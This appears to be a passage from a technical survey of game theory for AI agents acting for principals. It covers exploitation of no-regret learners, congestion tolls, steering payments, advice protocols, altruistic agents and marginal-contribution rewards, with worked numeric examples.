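| Fixed price of 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
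| Fixed price of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Free at first, then a price of 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| The elaborate series of offers | almost 0.50 | almost 0 | almost 0.50 |

The most exploitative plan achieves almost full welfare, because the buyer gets the item in nearly every round. A guarantee about total welfare therefore does not protect the buyer's principal. Exploitation can raise or lower total welfare, depending on what the seller would have done otherwise. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers, where the seller must also find out which buyer values the item most in each round.

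A planner can also weaken the welfare guarantee, because the error term includes the planner's regret. In the production game, the firm that produces 1/4 would earn 12.5% more by producing 3/16 if its rival's output stayed at 1/8. That shortfall counts as regret in the theorem, even though the firm earns more than it would at the ordinary equilibrium.

### How low swap regret protects an agent

Deng and colleagues prove that a planner facing an agent with vanishing swap regret can't earn more than its Stackelberg value plus a vanishing error. If swap regret is low, each action the agent uses often is close to a best response to the planner's average behaviour in the rounds when the agent used it. The planner could have earned about the same payoff in those rounds by committing to that average behaviour, so it earns at most about its Stackelberg value in them. Low external regret gives the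 same protection when the agent has only two actions or when the two players' payoffs always sum to the same constant.

The remaining swap regret can still let the planner gain a lot. Hartline shows that the planner's extra gain is at most a constant times the agent's swap regret, but the constant can be very large. Suppose an agent would earn 0.001 more per round by switching to an action that lowers the planner's payoff from 1 to 0. If the agent never switches, its swap regret is only 0.001 per round, but the planner gains 1 per round.

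Buyers whose values change need a stronger condition than low swap regret. Braverman and colleagues give a learning rule that also compares the agent's results at each value with what it would have earned by acting as if its value were lower. In the example, an agent with a value of 1/2 would notice that it would have done better by stopping when an agent with a value of 1/4 stopped. Against a buyer using this rule, the seller can earn at most what the best fixed price would bring in, plus a vanishing error.

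Forbidding an agent to bid above its value also helps, but less. The seller's best plan is then to lower its minimum price over time. In the example, the seller earns at most 0.29 per round, while the buyer keeps 0.17.

Finding a good plan may be difficult in general. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which a planner that doesn't know the learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to reach even its Stackelberg value against one mean-based learner, but can reach it efficiently against an agent with low swap regret. These results concern the hardest games, though, so a buyer can't rely on them for protection.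 Braverman and colleagues' seller can fix its whole series of offers in advance, without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed or which mean-based algorithm its agent runs.

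## Tolls, payments and socially minded agents

When a game's guarantee is poor, whoever runs the system can change what the agents pay or what they aim for. On the two roads, a toll worth half an hour on the narrow road makes the even split an equilibrium, with a total travel time of 75 hours instead of 100. With 50 cars on each road, a trip on the narrow road takes half an hour, so time and toll together come to 1 hour, the same as on the wide road. An agent that moved from the wide road to the narrow one would raise its own total to 1.01 hours.

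The toll alone doesn't help the principals. Each principal's travel time plus toll still comes to 1 hour, so the whole saving of 25 hours goes to whoever collects the tolls. If the collector shares the revenue equally among all 100 principals, whichever road their agents took, each principal's total falls to 0.75 hours.

This toll, which economists call a marginal-cost toll, equals the delay that one more car causes the 50 cars already on the narrow road. When each agent is a negligible part of the traffic and all agents trade time against money at the same known rate, such tolls make equilibrium traffic optimal in any network.

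### Tolls for a few large agents

With only a few agents, marginal-cost tolls can make things worse. Suppose two agents each have a direct road to their destination, and a road with x cars takes x hours. Each agent can also take a detour over two other roads and then the other agent's direct road. Without tolls, both take their own direct roads, for a total travel time of 2 hours.

The marginal-cost toll on a road with x cars is x − 1, because each car delays each of the others by an hour. If both agents take their detours, every road carries one car, so nobody pays a toll and each trip takes 3 hours. An agent that switched to its direct road would share it with the other agent, spend 2 hours and pay a toll of 1, for the same total of 3. Taking the two detours is therefore an equilibrium, with three times the optimal travel time.

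*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for affine costs, the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 3 under marginal-cost tolls, compared with 2.5 without tolls. The optimum is still an equilibrium under these tolls, so they do harm only when agents settle on a worse one. In the worst case, agents are indifferent between staying at the equilibrium and leaving it, as Hill and colleagues showed for worst cases in general, and many learners would drift away.

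A flat toll, which doesn't depend on how many agents use a resource, works better. In the three-agent game that reaches 5/2, even a tiny flat toll on every server breaks the bad equilibrium, because an agent pays the toll on three servers if it stays but only two if it switches back.

The generalised smoothness condition shows how this works in other games. If y agents use a resource in the optimum and z use it now, a flat toll τ adds τ(y − z) to the left-hand side. That term is negative wherever agents overuse a resource, so λ and μ have less to cover. For costs of the form ax² + bx + c, Paccagnan and colleagues find that the best flat toll is 3a. The condition then follows from

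y(z + 1)² + 3(y − z) ≤ 4y³ + z³/4,

which holds for all whole numbers y and z from zero upwards. So λ = 4 and μ = 1/4, and the bound falls from 9.58 to 16/3.

The best toll depends on what the designer knows:

| Toll | What it depends on | Affine | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.5 | 9.58 | 41.5 |
| Marginal-cost | The resource's cost function and current use | 3 | 13 | 57.4 |
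| Best flat toll | The resource's cost function | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.4 |
| Best toll that varies with use | The resource's cost function and current use | 2.012 | 5.10 | 15.6 |
| Best toll with full information | All resources and every agent's options | 2 | 5 | 15 |

Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues found the flat toll for affine costs in 2010, along with a toll that lowers the price of anarchy to 2 by using information about the whole game. Vittorio Bilò and Cosimo Vinci later extended the full-information result to polynomial costs. Tolls that use information about the whole game improve the guarantee little over tolls that use information about one resource at a time, and the latter still work when agents change their destinations or an operator adds a server.

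All the bounds in the table hold for coarse correlated equilibria, so they cover no-regret learners as long as the agents count tolls as costs when they learn.

*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total cost below twice the optimum in every affine congestion game, even if it dictates every agent's choice. The paper's taxes match that limit, apart from an arbitrarily small error. The designer sets them by solving an easier version of the planner's problem, which allows fractional loads and treats the number of users of each resource as a Poisson random variable. The factor of two comes from this randomness. If a resource costs each user x when x agents use it, and it has one user on average, its expected total cost is 2, while exactly one user would cost 1.

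The limit is lower when congestion matters less. If congestion makes up at most 10% of a lone user's cost, both the limit and the guarantee are 1.1.

A toll that is best for a whole class of games can be a poor choice for one of them. For affine costs ax + b, the best flat toll is about 0.87a. On the narrow road a is 0.01, so the toll would be less than 0.01 and 99 of the 100 cars would still take it. The toll of 0.5 is far better, but the designer has to know how much traffic to expect in order to set it. Judging a toll by its worst equilibrium also ignores its best one, and *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2021) evaluates taxes by both.

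### Payments that steer learners

Many games have a good equilibrium as well as a bad one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study a mediator that watches the agents play and pays them to move to the good one. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the target is a pure Nash equilibrium. In each round, an agent that plays its part of the target receives

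- α, a small bonus, if everyone else plays their part too;
- 1 + α if anyone else does not.

An agent's part of the target is then better than any other action by at least α, whatever the others do. If the others play their parts, the agent's own part is already a best response, and the bonus makes it strictly better. If someone else deviates, the agent might lose up to 1 by playing its part, but the payment of 1 + α more than makes up for the loss.

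If an agent's regret is r per round, payments included, it can therefore deviate in at most a share r/α of the rounds. The mediator pays the large amount only when somebody deviates, so with m agents each one receives on average at most

α + (m − 1) · r/α.

For ten agents with a regret of 0.0001 each, a bonus of 0.03 keeps the average payment to at most 0.06, and each agent deviates in at most 0.33% of rounds. If each agent's regret falls by a factor of 100, the mediator can cut the bonus to 0.003, and both limits fall by a factor of ten. Standard algorithms need about 10,000 times as many rounds to reduce regret that much.

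The average payment goes to zero, but Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for all no-regret agents. Some agents could collect the money whenever the mediator offers enough to disturb the bad equilibrium, then return to it once the budget runs out. They would depart from their best responses in only a limited number of rounds, so their average regret would still go to zero.

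Payments can shrink only if the target is already an equilibrium. The even split on the two roads isn't one, so the mediator would have to keep paying each of the 50 cars on the wide road 0.49 on every trip. In the three-agent game the optimum is an equilibrium, and steering can reduce the total from 15 to 6 with average payments close to zero. None of the tolls guarantees a result this good for affine games as a class. But the mediator has to know the game, the target and a bound on the agents' regret, and in large games it may be unable to find the optimum.

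The payments a mediator needs also depend on what it can observe. If the agents move once and simultaneously, it only needs to see their actions. In a game with several moves, a strategy also includes what an agent would have done at points that play never reached. If the mediator sees only the moves that happen, no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a stag hunt in which agents choose in turn and the hunt ends as soon as one of them goes for a hare. An agent whose turn never came cannot show that it would have chosen the stag, so the mediator has few chances to reward it and must pay a lot each time. With 100 agents, the payment would have to exceed 50, although no payoff in the game is above 1. Steering is still possible if the cap on payments rises over time, but it is much slower. Reducing the payments and deviations to a tenth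 can take 100 million times as many rounds.

Some good equilibria require agents to randomise or coordinate their choices. To reach these, the mediator must also send each agent a recommendation. The target behaviour is then to follow the recommendation, and the same kind of payment makes this the agent's best action.

The paper's experiments used standard benchmark games, so they don't show how language-model agents would respond. An agent whose regret stays at 0.05 per round could ignore a bonus of 0.05. Agents that plan ahead could also exploit the scheme. Suppose two agents each earn 0.5 whatever they do, apart from the payments. If they take turns deviating, one of them receives a payment of 1 + α in every round, so each averages about 1 instead of about 0.5. Each agent's regret is only α/2, but that is still too high for the guarantee to hold.

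Of the changes to a game considered so far, adding a platform's own bidder to a prompt auction has come closest to being tested with AI agents, but a solver chose the bids in that study.

### Advice that only some agents follow

Advice can also work without payments. *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (Mansour, Balcan and Blum, 2013) belongs to a line of work on leading players from bad behaviour to good, for example by publicly campaigning for a better way to play. Zhang and colleagues describe one such protocol, published by Balcan and others in 2014. Some players receive advice and at first follow it even against their own interest, while the rest keep switching to their best responses. In certain classes of games, the players end up close to the optimum. The protocol requires much more obedience than the steering scheme, which assumes only that players have low regret.

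In the three-agent game, one obedient agent is enough to get all three out of the bad equilibrium. If it switches to its first choice, its cost stays at 5. Each of the other two can then lower its own cost by 2 by switching as well, and once both have switched, all three agents have a cost of 2.

On the two roads, the advice works only as long as agents keep following it even though this is worse for their principals. If 30 agents always take the wide road as advised, the other 70 all choose the narrow one, and total travel time falls from 100 hours to 79. The 30 agents' trips still take an hour each, while everyone else's take 0.7 hours, so an individually aligned agent would stop following the advice.

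### Agents that give weight to others

Developers could instead build agents that care about the total. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each agent an altruism level α between 0 and 1 and let it minimise

(1 − α) · its own cost + α · the social cost.

A selfish agent has α = 0, and an agent with α = 1 cares only about the total. In affine congestion games, Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved that if all agents have the same α, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is

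(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The bound rises from 2.5 to 3 as the agents become more altruistic. Chen and colleagues show that the proof is a smoothness argument with λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3, so the bound also covers agents with low regret under their own altruistic objectives. They also give a three-agent game that reaches the bound.

The original three-agent game shows how concern for others can keep agents in a bad equilibrium. If one agent switches from that equilibrium to its first choice, its own delay doesn't change. But the switch adds 3 to the combined delay of the agents on the servers it joins and removes only 2 from that of the agents on the servers it leaves, so the total delay rises from 15 to 16. A fully altruistic agent therefore strictly prefers to stay. The total falls to 13 if two agents switch and to 6 if all three do, but no agent can achieve this alone.

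Selfish learners tend to leave this equilibrium, but altruistic learners that start close enough to it stay there. If developers set all three agents to the second choice by default, making the agents care about the total cost would keep it at 2.5 times the minimum.

The problem is even worse when agents share costs. Suppose ten agents split a service that costs 20, although an equally good one costs 1. A selfish agent pays 2 and would leave to pay 1. But if one agent leaves, the others still pay the full 20 and the total rises to 21. Agents with α = 1/2 are indifferent, and more altruistic ones stay. Chen and colleagues prove that for n agents the worst ratio in such games is n/(1 − α), which grows without bound as α approaches 1.

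Altruism does improve the best equilibrium. If all agents are fully altruistic, the optimum is always an equilibrium, because nobody can lower the total further. On parallel links, altruism also improves the worst pure equilibrium:

| Altruism level α | Worst case, affine congestion games | Worst pure equilibrium, parallel affine links | Upper bound for the best equilibrium, affine congestion games |
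|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Low regret alone cannot guarantee the improvement on parallel links. If ten agents each choose one of ten identical links at random, the expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if they spread out. Chen and colleagues show that choosing at random is an equilibrium at every level of altruism. As the numbers of agents and links grow together, the ratio between the two totals approaches 2. In valid utility games, altruism doesn't change the guarantee, which stays at half of the optimal welfare.

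### When only some agents are altruistic

If some agents are altruistic and others are selfish, the selfish ones can undo the benefit of altruism. Suppose 50 agents can take either a narrow road, which takes x/50 hours when x cars use it, or a detour that takes 2 hours. Another 50 agents can take either the same narrow road or a wide road that takes 1 hour. If everyone is selfish, the narrow road fills up until it also takes about an hour, so the 100 trips take about 100 hours in total.

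Now suppose the first group cares only about total travel time. Another car on the full narrow road would take about an hour and add about another hour to the others' combined travel time, so these agents consider the road no better than the detour. If they all take the detour, selfish cars from the wide road fill the space they leave, and the narrow road again takes an hour. The total is then 150 hours, and nobody benefits from the first group taking the detour.

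*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves that this ratio of 1.5 is the worst possible when each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, travel times are affine, and the network is built by joining roads in series and in parallel. The harm can be greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the traffic becomes entirely altruistic or entirely selfish. When travel times are polynomials of degree p, the worst ratio is 1 + p/2.

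Brown's result, motivated by benevolent self-driving cars among human commuters, also applies to tolls. A marginal-cost toll charges each agent for the delay it causes others, and an altruistic agent counts that same delay, so tolls can do just as much harm when half of the agents ignore them.

The example depends on the two groups having different roads to choose from. Brown reports that adding altruists never makes traffic worse on parallel roads that everyone can use. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) look for conditions that guarantee altruists will help in more complicated networks.

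With a few large agents, the known guarantee for mixed groups is weak. In affine congestion games where some agents are fully altruistic and others fully selfish, Chen and colleagues' general formula gives a bound of 7, though the true worst case may be lower.

### Rewards based on marginal contribution

A designer can also reward each agent for its marginal contribution, which is the difference its presence makes to total welfare. In a congestion game, the matching charge is the amount by which the agent raises the total cost. For a resource with x users and cost function c, this is

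x · c(x) − (x − 1) · c(x − 1) = c(x) + (x − 1) · (c(x) − c(x − 1)).

The first term on the right is the agent's own cost and the second is the marginal-cost toll. An agent facing this charge also ranks its actions as a fully altruistic agent would, because the total cost without the agent does not depend on its action. Marginal-contribution rewards, marginal-cost tolls and full altruism therefore create the same incentives, and all three have a worst case of 3 in affine congestion games.

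A designer can do better by choosing the agents' costs specifically to lower the price of anarchy. Chandan and colleagues give a linear program for this, and Paccagnan designs rewards for cooperative agents in a similar way. For a server that costs each user x when x agents use it, the rules compare as follows:

| Cost the agent responds to | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
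| Actual cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Best rule based on the server alone | 1 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.012 |

The best rule makes agents less sensitive to crowding, while marginal contribution makes them more sensitive. In the bad equilibrium of the three-agent game, an agent that returns to its part of the optimum has to join servers that others already use. Returning lowers the agent's cost from 4 to about 3.5 under the best rule but raises it from 7 to 8 under marginal contribution.

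The advice reverses when there are many small agents, because marginal-cost charges then lead to the optimum. A designer choosing between the two rules therefore needs to know roughly how large each agent is compared with the load on a resource.

A company that runs all the agents can program these costs into them. When the agents serve separate principals, the operator has to charge the difference between the designed cost and the actual one. The best rule would sometimes require a negative charge, but multiplying all its values by about 2.012 avoids this without changing the agents' choices between such servers. The tolls are then about 1.01 for a single user, 1.02 each for two and 1.06 each for three, so the best toll in this case is almost flat.
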